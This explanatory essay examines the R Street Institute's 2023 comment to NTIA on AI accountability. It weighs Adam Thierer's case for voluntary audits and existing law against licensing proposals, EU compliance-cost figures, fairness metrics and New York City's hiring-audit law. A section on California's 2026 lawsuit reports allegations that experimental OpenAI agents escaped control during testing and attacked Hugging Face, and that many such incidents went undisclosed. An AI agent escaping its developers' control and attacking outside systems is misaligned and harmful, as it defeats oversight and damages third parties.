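# The R Street Institute's 2023 Comment to NTIA on AI Accountability

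## The consultation and R Street's submission

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the US Department of Commerce agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023 it invited public comment on "AI accountability", meaning how people who build and use AI systems could show that the systems deserve trust, and what should happen when they do not. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets and limited government, submitted a comment written by Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there. He urged the government to rely on existing law, voluntary audits and consensus standards, and warned against requiring developers to have AI products certified before release. In March 2024 NTIA published its conclusions, in which it went further toward compulsory evaluation than Thierer wanted.

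### What NTIA asked

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on April 13, with 34 questions and a June 12 deadline. NTIA wanted to know which measures, voluntary or legally required, could give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy." The questions first address the purpose of audits and certifications, then practical matters such as what records developers should keep and what audits cost. Some bear directly on R Street's central arguments. NTIA asked whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should be released with quality assurance certifications (Question 18), whether the lack of a federal AI law was a barrier to accountability (Question 26), and what role government should have, "if any" (Question 30).

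NTIA's role in AI policy was to study and advise. It had not proposed a rule, so no regulation could follow directly from the comments, but it promised to draw on them, along with other public discussions, in writing a report. Commenters could supply facts, object to how NTIA had framed the problem and try to influence its recommendations. Their comments did not bind NTIA, and Congress and other agencies could ignore its recommendations.

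The proceeding has two docket numbers. R Street's filing carries NTIA's own number, 230407-0093. On Regulations.gov, where the government posts public comments, the number is NTIA-2023-0005.

The request drew on two recent federal documents. In October 2022, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, guidance with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems. In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which like NTIA is part of the Commerce Department, issued its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary process for managing the risks of AI systems that organizations design or use. The framework lists the traits of a trustworthy system, including reliability, safety, security, privacy, transparency and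 the management of harmful bias, and NTIA used that list in its request.

Thierer relies heavily on the AI RMF and quotes NIST's description of it as "risk-based, resource-efficient, pro-innovation, and voluntary." That is a fair description of how the framework works, but it doesn't settle whether the law should require more. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, called the framework "law- and regulation-agnostic," so supporters and opponents of binding rules can build on it equally well.

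### The vocabulary of the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about who checks an AI system, when, and whether the developer has any choice. NTIA acknowledged that the terms for these things were unsettled in 2023.

An audit is an evaluation of a system against stated criteria. An impact assessment is a structured review of the harms a system might cause, and usually the system's developer or user carries it out. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill before Congress in 2022, would have required companies holding large amounts of data to complete an impact assessment every year, describing how they designed the algorithm and what they were doing to reduce potential harm. NTIA observed in its request that "audit" often means an outside review and "assessment" an internal one, but that insiders or outsiders may do either. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*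 (Goodman, 2024), which NTIA eventually produced, reserves "audit" for independent evaluations. Thierer uses the word more loosely and counts the work of a company's internal auditors, so he and NTIA do not always mean the same thing when they endorse audits.

Certification is a finding that a system meets set criteria. A developer may seek it voluntarily as a mark of quality, and the nonprofit Responsible AI Institute was already offering such certificates when NTIA wrote its request. The law can also make certification a condition of release. The European Union's draft AI Act, which NTIA cited, required "conformity assessments" of certain high-risk systems (those likely to do serious harm to people's rights or safety) before anyone could deploy them. Licensing is compulsory government permission to build or release a system, such as the license a broadcaster needs from the Federal Communications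 Commission. A compulsory certificate has nearly the same effect on a developer waiting to launch, since the product stays off the market without it, but a private body can issue one.

Rules of this sort are ex ante, meaning they apply before a product is released. Ex post remedies, such as lawsuits, fines and product recalls, apply after harm or a violation has occurred. The distinction is based on timing rather than severity, so a large damages award can hurt a company more than a modest test before launch.

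Soft law consists of norms without legal force, such as codes of conduct, agency guidance and voluntary standards. The AI RMF is an example. Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a definition from legal scholars at Arizona State University, who say soft law sets real expectations that government cannot directly enforce. His list of soft-law tools starts with familiar ones, including meetings where companies, critics and officials write guidelines together, and "sandboxes," in which a regulator lets firms try something out under special rules. It also includes insurance markets, reputation, media pressure and ordinary competition between firms. This list is so broad that almost no industry would count as ungoverned, so a reader who accepts all of it as governance has already granted Thierer a good part of his argument.

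### Who answered

NTIA (2023) announced four days after the deadline that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. Goodman puts the total at over 1,440 and adds that an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves. About 175 came from organizations, or from people writing on behalf of an institution, and these divided as follows:

| Type of organization | Share of the 175 | Approximate number |
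|---|---|---|
| Industry, including trade associations | 48% | 84 |
| Nonprofit advocacy groups | 37% | 65 |
| Academic and other research bodies | 15% | 26 |

A few elected and other government officials also submitted comments. A think tank such as R Street, which both publishes research and campaigns for a point of view, could plausibly count as an advocacy group or a research body. The commenters were self-selected, so the percentages describe only who responded and can't be treated as a poll of the public, or even of the AI industry.

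### R Street and Adam Thierer

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market think tank, founded R Street in June 2012, according to the institute's *About R Street*. R Street describes its mission as supporting "free markets and limited, effective government," and it accepts no government funding.

Thierer had argued against precautionary technology regulation for years before NTIA requested comments. His book *Permissionless Innovation*, whose second edition came out in 2016, takes its title from his term for a policy default. Thierer (2023) explains in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* that under this default, government treats AI ventures as "innocent until proven guilty," so people are mostly free to create new things. He had also just served on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, which published its report in March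 2023. He disclosed his membership in the filing's opening paragraph and later cited the commission's report to support one of his recommendations. More than a dozen of the filing's footnotes cite his own earlier writing. None of this counts against the arguments, but readers who want the evidence behind them often have to consult that earlier work.

The most important of those works is the 40-page April 2023 study *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies*, which R Street submitted with the comment and which gives most of the reasoning behind the filing's bullet points. Thierer starts from what scholars call the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than governments can write rules for it. He adds that partisanship has made Congress unlikely to pass broad technology laws. He argues that soft law will have to fill the gap and is already doing so, through the ethical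 codes of professional and standards bodies and through voluntary audits that give those codes some structure. In his account, courts and existing agencies serve as a backstop when developers break their promises or cause harm. He sees bringing people together as government's best remaining role, and he proposes that NTIA and NIST form a standing committee to do it.

Gridlock in Congress is a reason to expect few new statutes, but Thierer needs a separate argument about the harm caused by delay to show that new statutes would be bad. He makes that argument elsewhere in the study. He also concedes there that some ex ante limits on AI "may eventually become more necessary," but he argues that policymakers should use the remedies they already have before adding new ones. This leaves him room to accept a binding rule later if the existing remedies fail.

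Thierer's position has changed little in its broad direction since 2023. In his House testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*, he called for a national "pro-innovation" framework modeled on the light-handed approach Congress took to the internet. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*, which he and a colleague wrote for the R Street Institute in September 2026, attacks a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

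### The filing

NTIA left the role of government for last, in Questions 30 to 34. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Thierer addresses it first. The order matters because anyone who works through 29 questions about how to scope, time and report an audit may reach Question 30 largely assuming that audits are needed. Thierer mentions only 12 of the 34 questions by number, and he thinks most of the first 29 have no easy answers because the values at stake are so hard to measure. NTIA had told commenters that they could skip questions, but the filing gave the agency little to work with on practical matters such as how often to audit a system or who should pay.

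Thierer then sets out seven priorities for the administration:

1. Start from a positive vision of AI, and keep policy from undermining its benefits.
2. Identify barriers to innovation, investment and competition, including compliance costs that would fall hardest on small firms and open-source projects.
3. Consider global competition and national security.
4. Respect the limits set by statute and the Constitution, including those that protect speech.
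5. Take stock of what existing agencies and courts can already do.
6. Recognize the trade-offs in demanding that AI systems be transparent or "explainable," and judge systems more by their results than by their design.
7. Encourage audits and impact assessments, but do not force them.

The comment recommends that NTIA work with NIST to build on the AI RMF, regularly bring together developers and other interested parties to agree on voluntary practices for particular uses of AI, and work with other agencies on digital literacy. Thierer hopes the digital literacy work would lessen public fear of the technology. NTIA could do all of this without new powers.

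That modesty fits the fourth priority, where Thierer complains that NTIA had opened a far-reaching inquiry without direction from Congress. This is a weak objection to the inquiry itself, because NTIA's job is to study and advise, and Thierer wants the agency to keep convening people about AI. It is stronger as a warning about what might come next. He argues that any agency would need clear authority from Congress to make audits compulsory, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could not use NTIA's request as a basis for new rules.

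Thierer also objects that the request "mentions innovation only once," in Question 7, where NTIA asked whether some accountability mechanisms "unduly impact AI innovation and the competitiveness of U.S. developers." His count is right for NTIA's running text, although the adjective "innovative" appears once in a quotation from another Commerce Department office, and the footnotes contain the noun only in names and titles. His complaint is fair as a remark about emphasis, but NTIA did consider the costs of regulation. In Question 28, it asked what might happen if accountability requirements imposed significant costs, how to reduce those costs, and how to weigh them against the benefits. Thierer does not mention that question by number, though in it NTIA was inviting the evidence he thought policymakers were neglecting.

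The word "licensing" does not appear in the filing or in any of NTIA's 34 questions, although Goodman's report, a year later, lists licensing among the subjects of the request. Thierer warns of a policy that treats innovations as "guilty until proven innocent" and makes them go through a "convoluted and costly certification process" before they can reach the market. A certificate that a developer must have before selling anything works much like a license. But Question 18, the part of the request closest to the policy Thierer describes, left open whether certification would be compulsory. He was warning against the strictest form that NTIA's idea might take, without claiming that the agency had proposed it.

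## The objection to approval before release, and the case for existing law

Thierer objects that compulsory certification treats new products as guilty until proven innocent, since developers must show that a product is acceptable before releasing it. He would rather require anyone who wants the product stopped, or wants compensation, to show that something is wrong with it, chiefly because waiting for approval keeps useful and sometimes life-saving products from the people who need them. His other reasons, drawn from his list of priorities, are the cost to small firms and to open-source projects (which publish their software for others to use and change), foreign competition, the limits of agencies' authority, and the power that regulators and courts already have to act when a product does harm.

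That last reason matters most, because delay and expense are decisive objections to approval only if something else deals with the harm. If existing law deals with it badly, some delay may be worth accepting.

### Delay and the burden of proof

The courtroom phrase overstates what is at stake for a company. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, whereas a company waiting for a certificate loses time and money. Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023) frame the choice better in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*. Their center, a research group skeptical of broad regulation, told NTIA that AI accountability comes down to cost-benefit analysis. On that view, a check before release is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the check plus the benefits lost while people wait. Thierer gives a figure for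 the cost of compliance but not for the harm prevented or the benefits lost.

Some evidence suggests that caution can do serious damage. Stout and colleagues cite research on Japan's retreat from nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster, which found that people used less energy and that more of them died as a result. But Japan shut down plants that people already relied on, whereas a certification rule would delay products whose value nobody has yet measured, so the loss is harder to estimate and could be large or trivial. Their more practical worry is that licensing could also slow repairs to AI products already in use, although a regulator could exempt urgent fixes.

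The case for requiring proof before release is stronger when the harm can't be undone, as with a death, than when a company can refund the customer for a useless product. It is therefore much stronger for a system that controls a medical device than for a spam filter, which Stout and colleagues feared the EU's broad definition of AI would cover. Thierer wants policy to be "risk based", which would seem to leave room for heavier checks on the riskiest systems, but in the filing he doesn't identify a level of risk at which he would accept them.

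His argument about foreign competition is less developed. He names no rival country and doesn't estimate how far a given delay would set the United States back. National security can also be a reason for regulation, since a rival gains if it can steal a powerful model from a careless American company.

### What the European cost figure covers

Thierer uses the EU's AI Act as his example of compliance costs. He writes that "the European Commission itself" puts the cost of the Act's mandates at roughly $193,000 to $330,000 upfront, plus $71,400 a year. He cites the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside contractors wrote for the Commission. One of them, the Brussels think tank CEPS, had explained the numbers in September 2021, well before Thierer used them.

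CEPS (2021) gives the same amounts in euros, as the estimated cost of setting up and maintaining an entirely new quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and corrects its products. The Act requires one only from providers of high-risk systems. A company bears the full cost only if it has no such system already, and adding another product costs less once the system exists. Thierer's use of the dollar sign is a minor error that slightly understated the burden, since a euro was worth slightly more than a dollar in June 2023. More seriously, his readers would take the figure for the ordinary cost of complying with the Act, when it is the cost of one requirement for a provider of high-risk systems that has no quality management system yet.

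The attribution is also wrong. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they had left this cost out of the official impact assessment because most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place, and including it would be "misleading". An EU official complained to Tech Monitor that critics were confusing the assessment with the contractors' study. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, who had warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, replied that the dispute depends on what fraction of AI systems will count as high-risk. His answer is reasonable, but nobody could determine that fraction in 2021.

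Thierer's broader point about small firms still holds after the correction. By CEPS's figures, a startup with one high-risk product and no quality system would spend between €550,000 and €687,000 over five years if it paid for maintenance every year. That would be a significant expense for a company of ten people, but not for Microsoft. Industry advocates give higher estimates. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000.

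Compliance costs are proportionally much smaller for the makers of the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that following the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models, including internal and external evaluations, would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build one. The estimate assumes San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months, and a second external evaluation after a failed first one. Expense is therefore a poor argument against applying approval rules to the few companies that train the most capable models, though it is a good argument against extending them to every small developer.

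These figures are still forecasts where they concern the high-risk duties. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The licensing dispute of 2023

Licensing became a prominent proposal in Washington four weeks before NTIA's deadline. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States needed an AI regulator. According to Stout and colleagues, such a regulator was discussed at the hearing as the means of running a licensing system.

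Thierer had published a commentary the day before, titled "What OpenAI's Sam Altman Should Say at the Senate AI Hearing". He cites it in the NTIA filing to support his claim that a "compliance-intensive regulatory regime" would be bad for American economic and strategic interests. The filing does not address the licensing debate more directly than this.

Other commenters were more direct about licensing. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, favored licensing or certification for the most capable models. Engine, which speaks for startups, and Generally Intelligent, an AI research company, objected. The International Center for Law & Economics also objected, under the heading "A central licensing regulator for AI would be a mistake".

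Stout and colleagues give two reasons why an established company might welcome rules that cost it money. First, a fixed compliance bill of, say, $1 million a year adds less to the cost of each unit for a company that sells more units. The second reason comes from the economist Oliver Williamson. In a market with one dominant firm and some small competitors, the small firms' costs largely determine the price. Suppose a rule adds $2 to their cost per unit and 50 cents to the dominant firm's. The price can rise by as much as $2, and the dominant firm then earns up to $1.50 more on each unit it still sells. Stout and colleagues don't accuse OpenAI of planning this, and the effect would follow even if Altman asked for regulation in good faith.

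The argument's reach depends on who needs a license. It applies fully if every AI developer needs one. If only developers of the most capable models do, most startups are exempt, and the competitors at risk are the few well-funded companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Those companies are still the ones that matter for competition at the top of the market.

Stout and colleagues also doubt that one agency could regulate AI. They compare AI to chemicals, which several agencies regulate according to use. One agency limits workers' exposure, for instance, while others deal with adulterated goods. They accept that licensing may suit narrow cases such as military weapons. They reject fear of superintelligence as a basis for new regulation, calling the systems of 2023 "essentially just advanced prediction engines", but concede that they might have to reconsider if AI advances.

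In *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Samuel Hammond (2023), an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees with Thierer that existing law could handle the harms of the AI of the day, and that the licensing and certification in the EU's draft would obstruct useful products while doing little to stop criminals. But he already thought that progress called for treating the most powerful systems separately, especially ones that nobody had yet built, and he would reserve the strictest tools, such as licensing or external safety audits, for these. He proposed a threshold based on the computing power needed to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Companies able to train models beyond it would have to disclose their plans and submit to outside audits of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and of operational security.

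He also made an unusual argument against regulating ordinary AI products. If rules make deploying current models less profitable, investors may fund stronger models instead, which would leave society less time to prepare for dangerous ones. By this reasoning, a person worried about catastrophe should want light rules for applications and strict rules for frontier models.

The weak point of Hammond's proposal is the threshold, which he wanted regulators to update as better methods and hardware made GPT-4's performance cheaper to match. Lowering it would extend the rule to more and more companies, which he wanted to avoid. He accepted that a computing threshold would eventually stop being useful, but defended it as a tool that would serve for about five years.

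The Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University took a position closer to R Street's. In *Public Interest Comment*, Chilson and Rinehart call markets the primary source of accountability, since customers can leave a company that serves them badly. They argue that government should intervene only after showing that a market failure exists or is likely, that its remedy would help, and that the benefits exceed the costs. Like Thierer, they put the burden of proof on the regulator, but they also explain how to meet it, which his filing does not.

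Chilson and Rinehart name two failures that AI could plausibly produce. Buyers may lack the expertise to judge a system, and a system may harm people who never bought it. Someone whose job application is rejected by an employer's software is not the software company's customer and can't switch to a competitor. By Chilson and Rinehart's own standard, the case for new rules would begin with these failures, although they warn that entrepreneurs often fill such gaps without help.

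### What existing law can reach

The market-oriented groups had good grounds to argue that many laws already applied to AI companies. Chilson and Rinehart list statutes against discrimination in jobs, housing and credit, all of which apply when software makes the decision. A person hurt by a driverless car can bring a product liability claim. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deception, and against practices that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Stout and colleagues make a similar case about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. Victims may be able to sue for defamation, emotional distress or false endorsement.

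On April 25, 2023, twelve days after NTIA's request appeared, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission agreed in a joint statement that their existing powers cover automated systems. As Chilson and Rinehart quote it, the agencies promised to protect people's rights "regardless of whether legal violations occur through traditional means or advanced technologies". The statement rebuts the idea that AI is beyond the law, but it doesn't show how many cases the agencies could bring, or whether their future leaders would want to. Thierer's observation that the federal government has over 2.1 million civilian employees doesn't show this either, since that total includes people who don't enforce these laws, such as park rangers and hospital nurses.

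Thierer's list of capable agencies is a problem for his own argument. It includes the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews many medical devices before they can be sold, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Existing law therefore already requires approval before release in fields where failure can kill people. Thierer could answer that he objects only to a new, general requirement for AI and would leave these sector rules alone. That position is coherent, and close to that of Stout and colleagues, who want medical devices to meet the same safety standards with or without AI. But it is much narrower than the complaint that prior approval treats innovators as guilty.

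Thierer also argues that compulsory audits would need clear authority from Congress. Goodman finds that some agencies already have the power to require independent evaluations, while others may need new authority. Thierer is right about the second group, but a statute would fully answer this objection. His free-speech objection would remain even then, because the Constitution limits Congress too. He fears that officials could use compulsory audits to interfere with platforms that rank or remove what people post, and he argues that since code is in some sense speech, algorithms are speech as well. That fear is reasonable for a social network's ranking system but much less relevant to software that screens tenants or reads X-rays.

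A deeper problem for the existing-law argument is the lack of evidence. A right to sue is of little use to someone who has no reason to suspect a violation, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told NTIA that victims often cannot learn that AI harmed them, or cannot prove it. A rejected job applicant, for example, does not see the score behind the decision. Goodman points out that the employer, too, may lack information about whether the data used to train its hiring system resemble its own applicants. Even the developer may be unable to help, since Chilson and Rinehart acknowledge that the makers of large language models may not fully understand how a model reaches certain results.

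Government lawyers can run into the same trouble. Chilson and Rinehart describe the dispute over Facebook's advertising tools, which allegedly let landlords and others keep housing ads from people on the basis of sex, religion or other protected traits. Under pressure from the Justice Department, Facebook's parent company Meta agreed in 2022 to drop one of the tools for housing ads. According to Chilson and Rinehart, nobody had formally established whether it discriminated in practice. They use the case to warn how hard bias is to measure. It also shows that enforcement after the fact can change a company's conduct without settling whether a tool discriminated. Testing and record-keeping duties, which Thierer wants to keep voluntary, would have helped to answer that question.

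### California v. OpenAI

A much larger test of existing law began on November 16, 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centers on an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, when hundreds of them got onto the internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

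Bonta relies on two laws that legislators wrote long before such agents existed. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and the state says OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on a connected computer. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law.

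The size of the penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted every user who received a misleading assurance, the total would be far larger. The court orders probably matter more than the penalties, since they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

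OpenAI disputes that it was negligent. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported only Bonta's own description of the case, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

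The suit supports Thierer on one point, since a state could bring a serious case against a leading AI developer without any statute about AI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes another suit, a ten-count complaint from June 2026 that combines consumer protection law with negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed. OpenAI therefore faces cases in several courts under several bodies of law at once, so relying on existing law is not always as light a burden as its advocates suppose.

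Requiring a certificate before release, as the proposal Thierer opposed would have done, would not have prevented the attack, because the agents ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. Those models would be covered only by a rule that applies during development, such as a license to build models or the security audits that Hammond wanted for the most powerful ones.

The evidence problem also looks different here, because Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, while a rejected job applicant may never know they were wronged. But finding out how often such incidents happened has been hard even for a state with subpoena power. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. The California Attorney General accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.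 OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the accusation is true, an ordinary plaintiff would have little hope of getting more.

Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets, so the damage in July was modest compared with what such agents might do. Action after the event was possible because there was an identifiable victim, a solvent defendant and a harm that people could recover from. Thierer's preference for acting after the event is easiest to defend when the first serious failure meets those conditions.

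## Voluntary or compulsory audits and standards

Thierer is content for companies to test their own systems or hire outsiders to do it. He thinks audits and impact assessments can build trust and help hold companies to their public promises, and he titles his advice on them "Encourage, but do not force". He opposes making them a legal duty because he thinks nobody can yet measure fairness and similar values reliably, and because transparency requirements may call for explanations that no one can give. He adds that compulsory audits could expose trade secrets and give officials power over online speech.

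### Measuring fairness

The R Street Institute's comment says that auditing an algorithm is "nothing like auditing an accounting ledger", where the numbers either add up or don't. People in a pluralistic society disagree about what fairness means, so an auditor has no agreed standard to check against.

Two measures of fairness can give opposite results for the same hiring tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a careful review would find 50 of the men and 30 of the women qualified. The tool advances 40 men and 24 women, all of them qualified. One common measure compares the share of each group that advances, which is 24% for women and 40% for men, a ratio of 0.6. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice works against a group (the "four-fifths rule"), so the tool looks unfair to women. Another measure looks only at qualified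 applicants. The tool advances 80% of them in each group (40 of 50 men and 24 of 30 women), so by this measure it looks fair.

The employer could satisfy both measures only by advancing some unqualified women. If 40 men still advanced, the employer would have to advance eight unqualified women ahead of six qualified women the tool had rejected. Which measure deserves more weight depends partly on how the employer decides who is qualified. If its standard penalizes career breaks for no good reason, the unfairness won't show up in the second measure. Thierer is right that an auditor can't use arithmetic to settle which measure should count for more.

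That doesn't mean audits should be voluntary. Accountants make judgments too, such as how much of a doubtful loan a bank will recover, and the law still requires listed companies to have their accounts audited. But accountants have agreed rules for such judgments, which AI auditors mostly lack. A legislature could choose one measure of fairness, or require companies to publish several and let readers judge. If it chooses one, it might choose badly, as New York City arguably did.

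### Explanations, outcomes and secrecy

Thierer also doubts that anyone can make complex AI systems fully explainable. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that listing a system's billion operations would not help a person understand its decision. He concludes that policy should address how a system performs in a particular setting, not its design.

That is a good argument against requiring a complete explanation before release, but a weak one against auditing results, since an auditor can count how many men and women a tool advances without knowing how it works. Thierer's preference for judging outcomes may even support a duty to measure them, because judging outcomes requires data, and an employer who expects bad results has little reason to collect it voluntarily.

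The risk to trade secrets depends on what the auditor sees and what the company must publish. Publishing a table of selection rates does not reveal code, but an auditor who examines training data could learn something a competitor would pay for. A confidentiality agreement reduces that risk but does not remove it.

Thierer's fear of political interference with speech is reasonable for social networks but has little to do with hiring software. It is therefore a better argument for exempting speech platforms than for leaving all audits voluntary.

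### The audit-washing paper

Thierer quotes *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022) to show that even supporters of audits have doubts. The paper is by Ellen Goodman, a Rutgers law professor who later wrote NTIA's report, and Julia Tréhu of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. In the passage he quotes, they call the field "still nascent" and say its basic elements need more work before anyone can count on audits to address algorithmic harms. They also call it "fanciful at this stage" to expect algorithmic audits to work like established financial ones, and on this point they agree with Thierer.

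Goodman and Tréhu disagree with Thierer about the remedy. They fear that audit-washing, in which a weak audit makes a harmful system look properly checked, will spread unless someone specifies more exactly what an audit must involve and more independent auditors enter the field. Thierer wants government to stay "design-agnostic" about audits at this early stage. Each company could then choose its auditor and criteria and keep a bad result to itself, which would make audit-washing easier. Goodman and Tréhu's paper supports his claim that audits were immature in 2023, but it offers little support for his argument that government should leave their design alone.

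In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that outside audits are better but need credible standards. They think standards written by the industry lack credibility.

### What other commenters wanted

Business groups mostly sided with Thierer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for a risk-based approach that would fill gaps in existing law, and it favored voluntary measures. So did Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large companies, and the Developers Alliance, a trade group for software developers. But BSA, which represents makers of business software, wanted compulsory impact assessments. These would intrude less than outside audits because companies usually carry them out themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted compulsory adversarial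 testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Other commenters favored compulsory audits or a compulsory accountability framework, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization; the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions; and Data & Society, a research institute. In Data & Society's *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023) argued that people can't protect themselves from algorithmic systems without a legal right to inspect them and demand changes. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) put the burden of proof on designers and deployers, where Thierer least wanted it, and said they "must demonstrate that their products are safe and effective". Researchers at Princeton CITP (2023), a university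 center for technology policy, asked for several overlapping mechanisms, which would make the quality of any single audit matter less.

The Chamber warned that audits could cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". That would be a serious expense for a small firm, but the cost depends on the kind of audit. Calculating selection rates from an employer's records takes far less labor than having experts attack a large model for weeks. Companies that use the same product can also share the expense, although sharing has a drawback, as New York City's experience shows.

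### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City has introduced the kind of compulsory audit that Thierer opposed. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Since July 2023, employers have had to get such an audit every year if they use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. They must also post a summary online and notify applicants. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race, as in the first measure above, but the law sets no passing score.

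Few employers seem to have done any of this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell students to search the websites of 391 employers in the fall of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

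The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit, and each decides for itself whether it does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

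Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, since a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among the 386 they could examine. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld worse results. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). The auditors among them said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Sixteen interviews are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but the researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

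In a larger study of the audits themselves, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. A single audit contains many ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to put it in the 53%, so this finding conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to.

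In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.9. If the tool also rejects 20 people of unknown sex and all of them are women, the women's rate falls to 45 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.75. Using this worst-case method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They recognize that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that those applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

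Some audits contained almost no information about the employers that posted them. The city lets employers that use the same tool pool their records, so an audit may include little or no data from the company relying on it. The city also allows artificial test data when there are too few real records. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

The city's choice of measure also caused problems. For tools that give each applicant a score, an early version of the rules compared the groups' average scores, and the final version compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*, argue that neither can reliably detect bias. For example, in one group of 100 applicants, half might score 90 and half 40, while in another group of 100, half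 score 60 and half 40. The overall median is 50 and half of each group is above it, so the ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But an employer who interviews only people scoring above 80 will see 50 from the first group and none from the second. Comparing the averages, 65 and 50, would have shown a gap, with a ratio of 0.77, but that measure misses other kinds of difference.

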